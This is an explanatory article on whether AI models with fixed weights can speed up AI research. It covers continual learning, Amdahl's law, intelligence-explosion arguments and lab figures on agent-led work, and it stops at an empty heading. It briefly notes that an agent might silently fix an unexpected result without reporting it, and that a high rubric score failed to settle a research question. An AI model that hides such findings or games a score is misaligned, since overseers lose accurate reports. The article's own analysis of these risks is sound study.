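# Can AI models that do not learn on the job accelerate AI research?

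## What is a frozen-skill model, and what would it mean for one to speed up AI research?

A frozen-skill model, or frozen model, is an AI model that stops learning when its training ends. Training stores what the model learns in its weights, the numbers inside it. These stay the same while people use the model, even if it runs a thousand experiments, whereas human researchers get better at research by doing it. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are frozen models. Their makers now use them to write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next models, and researchers disagree about how much this can speed up AI research.

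### Training and use

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of simple computing units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight that controls how strongly one unit affects another. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, explains that the weights start as random numbers and that training adjusts them step by step until the network produces useful output. Most of this training happens in one long run over an enormous body of text. Developers then adjust the weights further, for example with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer human raters prefer. All of this happens before release, so the weights do not change when a user tells the model in a chat that it did a good job.

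The model reads text as tokens (word pieces) and writes more tokens in reply. Its context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of Google's older models, had a window of roughly 2 million tokens, or about 25 novels. A model in use therefore draws on its weights, which are the same for everybody, and on the text in its window, which belongs to one session. The next session uses the same weights but includes nothing from the earlier conversation unless software saved that text and puts it back in the window.

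Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues define a frozen system formally in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. They give a system an internal state z(s,t), which holds whatever it has retained from past experience by turn t of session s. The system's reply to an input x is drawn at random from a probability distribution p( · | z(s,t), x). The system is frozen if z never changes from its starting value, so that the distribution of replies depends on x alone. This definition is stricter than common usage, since a chatbot that takes the user's previous message into account isn't frozen, even if its weights are fixed. In the debate about AI research, "frozen" refers only to the weights, and a frozen model may have as much text in its context window as will fit.

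Developers have reasons to keep a model's weights fixed. Training a network on something new tends to overwrite what it learned before. Researchers first saw this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still occurs in large models. A model that learned from every user would also learn from malicious ones. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned, as Transformer reports, that the results of safety tests done before release may not apply to a model that keeps learning afterward.

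### Four things that go by the name of learning

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a routine software upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked as an agent, meaning a model that runs in a loop of observing, taking an action such as running code, and observing again. It tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. Whether Claude can use what it found out about that flag in later work depends on what kind of learning the system has.

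The lesson stays in the context window for the rest of the session, so the model can use it. This is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to information in its current input without any change to its weights. The adaptation is lost when the session ends. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated in-context learning in 2020.

The agent could also write the lesson down, and a later session could fetch the note and place it in the context window. Notes, logs and searchable databases are part of what *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls the harness, which is everything around the model that turns it into an agent. Chatbots that seem to remember their users work this way. Transformer compares them to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Notes last, but someone or something has to find the right one at the right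 moment, and the model reads it each time as if for the first time. It is an open question how well notes can supply project memory, which is what a researcher learns by working on a project: what was tried, what failed and why.

If the session changed the weights, the model could carry the lesson into every later session without looking anything up. Continual learning here means lasting improvement from experience during use, which normally involves changing the weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues use the term more widely, to include in-context learning and notes. Early versions exist in research. Test-time training, as Chen and colleagues define it, updates the weights during deployment in response to the current query or session, and these updates typically last only as long as the session. In Google's Titans design, the main model stays frozen while a small memory module beside it changes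 its own weights when something surprising happens. HOPE, a later Google model with faster and slower layers, had at most 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion for the company's Gemini 3 Pro.

Finally, the company may train a successor. Records of the incident could go into the training data, and the next model might know about the flag from the start. This training changes weights permanently, but they are the weights of a different model, and the developer decides what to train it on and when. For that reason, Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count new releases as continual learning. A frozen model can learn in context, use notes and have successors, and lacks only weight updates during use.

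### One turn of the research cycle

Building a leading model takes two broad kinds of work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes them through the two main jobs at AI companies. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep the runs from crashing, fix bugs and assemble datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get scarce computing power.

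Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more from the same amount of computing if its training text contained less junk. To test this, she plans to train two small models, one on the usual text and one on filtered text, and compare them. Someone has to write the filter and the evaluation, start the two runs on the company's chips, and monitor them. The team then analyzes the results to judge whether any difference is real or would vanish with another random start. Depending on the answer, they drop the idea, repeat the test at a larger scale, or adopt the filter. If they adopt it, the filter goes into the core training run for the next flagship model, and only then does it improve anything users will see. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the cycle in much the same way and adds that a failure at any one step can hold up the whole loop.

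The steps require different skills. Writing the filter to a given specification is a bounded research task, meaning that its goal and test of success are fixed in advance. Picking the idea and knowing when to give up on it take research taste, which is skill at choosing problems and experiments and at judging results. The team also relies on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that practitioners have not written down or cannot fully write down, such as a sense of which odd measurements indicate a problem. According to OpenAI, people there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up only a minimal share of its coding agents' output in August 2026.

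The cycle produces algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and software that give more capability from the same computing power. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, measures this progress by the fall in the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. If that amount falls tenfold, a company with the same chips can train as though it had ten times as many. The article's best guess is a fall of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, so the pace is fast but very uncertain. Much of the gain may come from improving the training data, as the filter above does, so the term "algorithmic" is slightly misleading.

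Some of the gain from better algorithms also depends on the size of the training run. An earlier estimate put the total improvement from algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed key innovations one at a time from small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Part of the gap exists because some innovations help more in larger training runs. In one of their comparisons, which Epoch AI reproduces, the now standard transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one scale of computing and 26 times as efficient at a scale thirty times larger. An agent that runs many small experiments could miss such improvements, however well it runs each one.

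### Three claims that are easy to run together

To say that frozen models "accelerate AI research" can mean three quite different things.

- **Human-directed acceleration.** Frozen models speed up research whose direction people set. The measure is the acceleration factor: the pace of AI progress with AI assistance, divided by the pace there would be without it. A factor of 1 means no effect.
- **Full automation.** Frozen models carry out the entire cycle without people, including the choice of problems and the decision about what goes into the next large training run.
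- **Software intelligence explosion.** AI progress feeds on itself and keeps accelerating through better software alone, with computing hardware held fixed.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a two-part mechanism for the explosion in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, and this workforce produces still better systems, which enlarge the workforce again. They single out software because labs can use an improved model for research almost at once, while new chips and the factories that make them take years. They judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

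A frozen model can accelerate human-directed research even if the two stronger claims are false. For example, a research project might take ten weeks, with eight for coding, running and routine analysis and two for choosing the experiments and judging the results. If a frozen model does the eight weeks' share ten times faster and doesn't help with the rest, the project takes 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 weeks, which is about 3.6 times faster. If all AI research looked like this project, the acceleration factor would be about 3.6, a very large effect. But the work would still stop without people, because nobody would choose the next experiment. The acceleration also wouldn't sustain itself. If the faster research produced a successor that did the coding share ten times faster again, the project would take 2.08 weeks and the factor would rise only to 4.8. It could not exceed 5 until a later model took over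 some of the choosing and judging, because that work would still take two weeks.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic has already run into this limit, since Claude now writes code faster than people can review it. Toner and colleagues add a variant in which each round of automation uncovers a new kind of work that only people can do, so progress may be very fast but still need people. Even full automation does not guarantee an explosion. In what they call the "fizzle" version, AI systems take over more and more of the research, but their discoveries are too small to drive the next round of improvement, and capabilities level off. Whether that happens depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, which economists study with growth equations.

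The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers explains why the step repeats. If people design a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and so can each successor. The conclusion follows only if each machine actually does what it is capable of, which wars, shortages or a decision to stop could prevent.

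### Frozen in use, replaced every few months

Good's argument doesn't require a machine to alter itself while it works, because each machine builds the next. Frozen models have also improved from one generation to the next. Anthropic's best model was Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview by April 2026. Staff at AI companies often start using a new model before its public release. "Frozen" therefore describes one model generation, meaning a single trained model in a series, and not the series as a whole.

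A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that it can complete at a given success rate. Anthropic reports that, at a 50% success rate, Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of 12 hours a year after that. Opus 3 itself learned nothing from two years of use, and the gain came from replacing it with newly trained models. It is a separate question how much of what people learn on the job models can get from retraining.

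Five months between models is short for the industry, but it is long enough for a person working on one research problem to learn things about it that were in no training data at the start. A frozen model can keep what it learns only in its context window and its notes. In a popular post of June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and sceptics about frozen models doing research start from the same limitation.

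## Why do some people think AI research needs models that learn on the job?

Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, describes spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy up transcripts, pick clips for social media and help him write essays. He rated them 5 out of 10. The models did not improve over time, whereas a new human editor who also started at 5 might get better over the following months. Patel uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that could fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

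Other writers have made related arguments about research. Put together, the sceptical case has five premises:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they learn while doing it.
2. Notes, prompts and long inputs cannot give a frozen model the same benefit.
3. Training in advance cannot make up for this, because models learn too slowly and the work keeps changing.
4. A model cannot pick up the ability to learn by imitating people who learn.
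5. AI research needs this kind of learning, above all in the search for a better learning algorithm.

If all five are true, frozen models cannot fully automate AI research. They could still speed up research that people direct, and Patel accepts something similar for office work. In June 2025, he guessed that if AI progress stopped that day, models would do many subtasks passably, but less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear.

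### 1. People get good at a job by doing it

Patel thinks people are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements with practice. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and a model would be easy to train. But each lab prepares its slides in its own way and has many such small tasks, so Patel doubts it would be worthwhile to build a training pipeline for each one when a person can learn them on the job.

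Few people dispute that humans become useful by learning on the job, but machines may not have to become useful in the same way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that companies would build their work around what models can do, and would not give up as soon as a model failed to fit a job designed for a person.

He also quotes a reply from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thought that something other than on-the-job learning held models back on most useful tasks. At the time, models working alone on software could not match a person who had three hours, which is too little time to learn a job. This reply was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because models can now complete tasks that take people well over three hours. As models stop failing for simpler reasons, lack of experience becomes a more likely cause of the remaining failures.

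### 2. Notes cannot replace practice

Patel compares prompting to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries once, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. No student will play well on the first try, however good the notes become. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published in August 2026, he imagines an infinite line of students who write the notes for each other. He still thinks that no text would be enough, and that at some point the experience has to go into the brain.

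He encountered a milder version of the problem in his own sessions with models. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for about four paragraphs, then improved because it had seen how he rewrote them. That improvement was lost when the session ended. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can summarise a long session and continue from the summary. Afterward, it would often undo an optimisation that he and the model had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it.

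Mowshowitz thinks better technique would solve much of this. Patel could put his past rewrites in the context window, and he could explain the optimisation in a code comment, which the model would see before removing anything. Mowshowitz had not tested the second idea. He also thinks the saxophone comparison understates what a user can do, since the user can start the model from the same state any number of times, give it far more text than a student could read, and have it write software to help.

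Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the same problem with Patel in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”*. Amodei said that unfamiliarity with the codebase was not among the main complaints he saw about Claude Code, and that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote any code. Patel objected that coding is a special case because the codebase acts as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei answered that Patel was conceding the point for coding. If a model can get from reading the codebase what a new employee takes six months to learn, then having the code in its context window replaces learning on the job.

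Patel wrote that text summaries would be brittle outside software engineering. A large part of AI research is software engineering, and its experiments leave behind code, logs and measurements, so it is closer to his exception than to learning the saxophone. The premise is therefore weakest for writing and fixing code. It is stronger for judgments that people rarely write down, such as the sense that a result is too good to be true. How much of a researcher's memory of a project can be kept in written records like these would have to be tested.

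### 3. Training in advance cannot fill the gap

Yarrow Bouchard's essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), first posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that developers cannot train every skill into a model before release. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000.

The main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated records of human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard compares this with a deliberately exaggerated estimate of about 23 years of practice for a person who played 16 hours a day from birth and turned professional at 35. Dividing 60,000 by 23 shows that people learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast as AlphaStar.

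The speed of learning matters because opponents adapt. Bouchard expects AlphaStar to have the advantage in a best-of-five match, but expects a professional who plays it a hundred times over a month to find its weaknesses and win. Some top players guessed that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because the top league is so small that the same people kept playing it and learned how to beat it. Bouchard considers research one of the most changeable occupations and concludes that a system that cannot adapt from a little data cannot do research as people do. On this view, even a model that updated its weights every night would fail if it needed thousands of examples for each lesson.

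The 2,500-fold figure comes from one game-playing system and compares amounts of experience. AlphaStar gained its 60,000 years of experience in far less actual time, and every copy had the skill after training. Amodei also doubts that training should be compared with a person's learning. A person starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while a model starts with random numbers, so he places training somewhere between evolution and human learning. On that view, in-context learning is the closer match to learning on the job, and it can work from a few examples. Research also differs from StarCraft because a researcher running an experiment has no opponent who studies their habits in order to beat them. In November 2025, Bouchard stated that no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any field, but models have since done so, at least in mathematics.

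Bouchard, citing the philosopher Toby Ord, adds that more computing power cannot close the gap. Ord calculates that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already have would take about five times the electricity that the world generates in a year. Patel cites another estimate of Ord's, that a gain comparable to one step in the GPT series would need about a million times as much computing for reinforcement learning. Amodei says that Anthropic sees the same kind of steady gains from reinforcement learning as from earlier training. But he describes results in which performance rises with the logarithm of training, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the amount of training. He and Ord may therefore disagree mostly about how large the multiple is. Better methods would also reduce the computing needed. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold improvement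 a year, six years of algorithmic progress would reduce it by a factor of a million, though that rate may not apply to reinforcement learning.

AI companies pay for many practice environments in which models learn skills such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this is a waste of money if models will soon learn such skills on their own, and that AGI is not close if they won't. Amodei says the training is not meant to cover every skill. He recalls that early GPT models, trained on a broad range of text, could continue a list of house sizes and prices, which amounts to a rough linear regression that nobody had taught them. He expects training on many tasks to generalise in the same way.

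### 4. Imitating a learner does not produce a learner

Language models get much of their ability from imitating text written by people who were learning all their lives. Some sceptics argue that even a very good imitator cannot pick up the ability to learn this way, and they start from a demanding definition of continual learning.

Their standard examples of such learning are a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, the board-game program AlphaZero, and a human brain over a lifetime. Each has one rule for choosing the next action and another for permanently changing its weights (in the brain, roughly, its connections) so that later actions are better. Such a learner gains new concepts as well as new facts. It can start with no knowledge and become an expert by building on what it has already learned, and it can find strategies that nobody showed it. Storing the user's favourite colour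 in a database would not count as this kind of learning. They also argue that no set of notes could save a 15-year-old the twenty years it takes to become a leading expert.

The argument then goes step by step:

1. Take the Atari program as the teacher. It begins with random weights and improves over a million steps. Call its weights at step t θ(t). Its move depends on θ(t), and an update rule then turns θ(t) into θ(t+1).
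2. Train a transformer, the kind of network inside language models, to predict the teacher's next move from the record of play so far. Then freeze it. Its own weights, φ, are now the same at every step.
3. Let this copy play on after the record ends. To continue as the teacher would have, it must work out the effect of millions of further updates to θ. It can do this only in its activations, the temporary numbers that a network computes while it processes an input.
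4. An ideal imitator that could search through all possible programs would find the teacher's learning algorithm and run it. Training a transformer searches only among the things a transformer can compute, and it settles on whichever of these comes closest to the teacher's behaviour.
5. The copy may therefore play as well as the teacher did in the record, but it will not keep improving beyond that. The only practical way to get the result of millions of updates is to carry them out, and a system that does this is no longer just imitating.

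For people, this means a model could imitate a student as she is today, or as she would be after a month of introductory category theory, which is in its training data, but it could not imitate how she would change over years of building a new field.

However, a language model can write down an intermediate conclusion, read it back and continue, so a long chain of written reasoning can contain many more successive steps than the network has layers. The sceptics respond by imagining a model that is trained on text without any linear algebra and then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. They predict that it could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books. For each word it produced, it would have to interpret the textbooks using weights that were never trained on even basic concepts such as matrices, and its own notes would be just as hard for it to understand.

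Nobody has run this experiment. Defenders of in-context learning reply that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit its own way of reading. They also doubt that AI research needs anything so deep, because statistics, optimisation and machine learning are already well developed and the model learned them in training.

Another reply concedes that the weights must change, and proposes to train them on what the model worked out in context. The model solves problems in a long session, and its successful reasoning becomes training data for the same model or a new one. Researchers have also trained networks that turn a document into a small set of weight changes. Sceptics still doubt that a closed group of language models could invent useful new concepts and train them into itself. Success in mathematics would not convince them, because there the system can use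 a proof checker to find out which of its results are correct.

Since 2022, researchers have also tested imitation experimentally by training transformers on the learning histories of game-playing agents, an approach they call algorithm distillation. They report that the trained model gets better as it plays, even though its weights stay fixed. Critics respond that the model only reaches more quickly a level of play that was already in its training data. If they are right, it has learned the game from those agents without learning how to learn.

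Even if the argument is right, a frozen model might reproduce the small amount of learning a person does in a minute, and language models could still become superintelligent. The argument's strength depends on how much new understanding a model would have to build up before its successor arrives.

### 5. AI research needs this kind of learning

Some people expect AI companies to train a superhuman AI researcher first and then have a million copies of it work out how to build a system that learns from experience. In December 2025 Patel called this "super implausible". People have been looking for the algorithm behind general intelligence for most of a century, and he does not believe that a system without a child's basic ability to learn will find it. He also thinks companies would not need to teach their models to make PowerPoint slides if they were about to automate their best researchers.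 This is weak evidence, because companies also have customers who want slides now.

A comment below *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* disputes the inference. It argues that the agents would only have to speed up the research by which people would solve the problem anyway, and that they could do this without learning as a child does. The commenter suggests that the remaining 5 to 15 years might shrink to 1 to 3 if models did nearly all the coding and were good at analysing experiments.

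That is an acceleration factor of about 5, the limit in the earlier ten-week example if people still do all the choosing and judging. The reply is logically sound, but its numbers are optimistic unless models also take over some of that work.

Mowshowitz reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had responded similarly to Patel's June essay. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Kokotajlo gave even odds that it would do so by the end of 2028, because he expected research to speed up once AI became better at coding than any person.

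The December commenter also proposes looking at the whole organisation instead of the single agent. Thousands of copies could gather experience while others turned it into training tasks and updated the models. Suppose this collective needs a thousand times as much experience as a person to learn something, but has 10,000 copies gathering it at human speed. It would gather enough in a tenth of the time a person would take. This approach fails for skills that nobody can practise in parallel. The commenter's example is winning a war. In AI research, the largest training runs might be another example, since a company can afford only a few.

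A narrower ability might be enough for research. A commenter on *Sparks of RSI?* described automating routine AI research as the nearest plausible route to recursive self-improvement (RSI), or AI improving AI, ahead of continual learning, because developers can train models for it directly on tasks whose results a computer can check. On this view, a model has to be good at AI research, the field its developers know best, but it doesn't need to be able to learn any job. Greenblatt likewise expected full automation of AI research to come before models matched the best people at learning from little data. This is the most serious challenge to the sceptical case, though it depends on research consisting largely of work that a computer can check.

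In February 2026, Amodei estimated that coding models gave a total speed-up of 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier, all without continual learning. Patel pointed to a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but were actually about 20% less productive. He also asked why no company with the best coding model had gained a lasting lead. Amodei replied that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and that the effect had only just become large enough to matter. Amodei's estimate is weak evidence because he was judging his own company's product, but even if it is correct, a speed-up of this size is consistent with Patel's view.

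Amodei thought that existing training and in-context learning might be enough to turn frozen models into what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", or at least get most of the way there. He also saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. Other insiders disagree about how hard that problem is. Transformer reports that the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever sided with Patel, while Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods that update the weights may be closer than people commonly assume.

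In December 2025, Patel expected companies to release something they would call continual learning within a year, and thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. In August 2026, he still wrote about continual learning as something to come, and still thought that models that can only leave notes for the next session will not do whole jobs as well as people. He did not discuss the automated researcher again.

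Patel changed his emphasis on what would happen after a company made progress on continual learning. In December he expected that the first company to do so would not gain a runaway lead, because rivals would copy its method and each additional deployed instance of the model would learn less than the one before. By August he expected continual learning to make a lead more valuable, since the best model would get the most use and therefore learn the most.

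### What evidence would count against each premise

The claim about imitation rests partly on a definition of real learning that excludes notes and context. The prediction that a frozen copy will stop improving where its teacher's record stops is empirical, as are the other four premises. The premise about AI research matters most, because if research needs only a narrow set of skills that training can supply, the rest of the argument could be true of office work without preventing frozen models from automating research.

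| Premise | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| People are useful mainly because they learn on the job | Skilled new employees do about as well in their first week as after a year on the same project |
| Notes cannot replace practice | Over a project of several months, a frozen agent with notes and logs improves as much as a person who worked on it throughout |
| Training in advance cannot fill the gap | Models that have trained on a wider range of tasks need fewer and fewer examples to master an unfamiliar one |
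| Imitating a learner does not produce a learner | A frozen student, trained on learning histories that stop early, goes on to do much better than anything in them |
| AI research needs this kind of learning | Frozen models choose, run and judge their own experiments for months, and their methods improve the next model as much as those of human-led teams |

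## How much of AI research can be split into bounded tasks?

A model that does not learn on the job can still do a bounded research task without knowing the project's history, because whoever assigns the task supplies the goal and the test of success. If AI research consisted mostly of such tasks, the model's inability to learn would matter much less. Estimating their share requires a list of what AI researchers do.

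### Six kinds of work

Economists who study automation often start from O\*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks. Its closest match to an AI researcher has 15 tasks. The first is to analyse problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work more finely, into more than 60 tasks in six categories. Epoch AI tried to split a task whenever AI might take over one part much earlier than another. For example, it split operational work into monitoring training runs, keeping the computing cluster healthy, and keeping released models stable for their users.

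Epoch AI rated how far current AI automates each task, which is different from whether the task can have a fixed goal and test. The six categories sort roughly as follows by whether their tasks can have both.

| Category | What it includes | Can the goal and test be fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where computing power goes | Rarely. The payoff may take months to appear, and nobody sees what the rejected option would have brought |
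| Design | Research ideas, experiment plans, engineering specifications | Partly. A reviewer can check a plan for errors, but not whether the experiment is worth running |
| Build | Code and datasets | Mostly. Code passes its tests or fails them |
| Run | Training runs, evaluations, hardware, serving models to users | Mostly. A crashed run either recovers or doesn't |
| Analyse | Results of experiments, behaviour of models, other people's work | Partly. A team can fix a statistical test in advance, but not the explanation of a surprise |
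| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Partly. Facts are easy to check, and usefulness to the reader is not |

People can also turn an open question into a bounded task by inventing a score for it. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, people chose an open problem in AI safety and wrote the scoring rubric, and Claude agents designed every experiment. The winning result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and someone had to notice that its high score had not settled the original question.

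### Where AI companies use agents

OpenAI sorted the text that coding agents wrote for its research staff from January to August 2026 into Epoch AI's categories. Output grew in every category, notably in technical help and the monitoring of training runs. The largest category in January was code for research and infrastructure. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total.

The growth in technical help changed how researchers sought support. Several teams had held office hours for researchers whose experiments would not run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the requests moved to.

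These figures measure how many tokens agents write for each kind of work, which may not reflect how much they matter to it. A decision to drop a project can fit in one sentence, while the code for a single experiment may run to thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents influenced many decisions. OpenAI's own statement that people still judge which ideas to pursue is better evidence that agents mostly don't influence these decisions. People also steer the work after handing it over, since more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

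*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applies Epoch AI's rating scale to Anthropic's own research. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the AI's part in them. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, meaning it completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. It did at least large parts of the task in over 90% of the work, and was fully autonomous in none. An obvious weakness of these figures is that they rely on Claude's ratings of its own contribution.

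### What researchers expected in 2024

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each. They thought writing prototype code, debugging it and monitoring training runs would be easier for AI. They expected high-level planning and analysing results to be harder, because both require deep reasoning about new situations. They disagreed about how hard detailed planning and performance engineering (making a working system faster or cheaper) would be.

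All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation, but they disagreed about how far it would go. Two predicted that agents would independently turn plain-language descriptions into code and experiments, which might cover half or more of their current work. At the other extreme, one called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

The order has held up well, and the pace has been closer to what the optimists expected. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents now succeed at 79% of training-run checks but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that serves models to users. A computer can test whether this software gives the right output at an acceptable speed, so these failures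 show that a task can be bounded and still be too hard for the model.

Six of the eight interviewees stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are extremely important, but their accounts suggest that these take little dedicated time. All of them described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. One called the choice of topic "such high leverage" because a project on an unimportant question stays unimportant however well the team carries it out. Bounded tasks therefore seem to account for a large share of research hours but a much smaller share of the influence on the result.

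The interviews also give two reasons to doubt that research splits cleanly into bounded tasks. First, the steps are nested. A researcher coding an experiment may hit an unexpected result, form a hypothesis about the cause and design a smaller experiment to test it, and the answer may change the original question. An agent told only to finish the code might fix the oddity without mentioning it. Second, one participant thought that people doing something for the first time need to write the code themselves, because they have to see every decision in it to understand what goes wrong later. An Anthropic employee described something similar in 2026, saying that on days when everything broke, they no longer knew what they had been working on.

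Better reports from agents could reduce both problems, but reading them would take some of the time that delegation saves.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which bears the name of the computer designer Gene Amdahl, has a simple formula. Suppose that a fraction p of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays as it was. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − p and the faster part takes p/k. The speed-up of the whole is therefore

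1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

In the ten-week project described earlier, p is 0.8 and k is 10, which gives 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, with a limit of 1/0.2 = 5. Other shares have other limits:

| Share of the work that speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Raising the models' share of the work from 80% to 95% nearly doubles the overall speedup, even if they are still only ten times faster. So it matters a lot whether the last few kinds of work can become bounded tasks.

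The law also applies to Anthropic's 26%, the share of work that Claude leads. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that the index weights tasks by human working time. If those weights match the time the work would take without AI, and Claude did everything it leads instantly while nothing else changed, the total speed-up would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Any larger gain has to come from the work that people and Claude share.

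Faster work does not speed up AI progress by the same factor, because progress also depends on computing power. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses in its post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that staff would have to work about five times faster for AI progress to double. Anthropic had estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the fourfold productivity gain it observed, or about fortyfold. Both figures are guesses, and they differ by a factor of eight.

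### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's law describes one job with fixed parts. A laboratory has many jobs and many people, and it can reorganise.

A lab can move people to the slow part of the work. Suppose it has ten specialists, eight who code and two who choose experiments and judge results, all fully occupied. If the coders become ten times faster and nobody changes jobs, the lab finishes no more projects than before, because the other two cannot take on more. If about five of the coders switch to choosing and judging, output rises 3.6-fold. The formula's answer already includes this reassignment. It also assumes that the people who switch are equally good at the new work, which is doubtful if research taste takes years to acquire.

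A researcher can also run several projects at once. In the ten-week project, the models' share shrinks to 0.8 weeks and the researcher's stays at 2, so the project takes 2.8 weeks. If she starts the next project while the models work on the current one, she can finish a project every 2 weeks, which is five times her original output. She then reaches the formula's upper limit with models that are only ten times faster, provided that she doesn't need the result of one project to plan the next.

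OpenAI's researchers already work somewhat like this. In October, more than two thirds of them had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once, The Rundown AI reports. This is less common among all users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Just over 10% of them manage three or more agents at once at some point each week, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues.

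The slow 20% of the work could also shrink or grow. A team that used to spend a week arguing about which of five data filters to test could test all five, if it has the computing power, and so spend less time choosing. But people who delegate also have to write goals and tests and check the results, which could add to the slow part.

A reader of Redwood Research's blog makes a related objection to measuring the "fraction of work done by AIs", which is that companies with AI do different work than they would without it. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of software errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but Anthropic presents it as work that would not have happened otherwise, so Claude did not save four years of human work.

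### Acceleration without research taste

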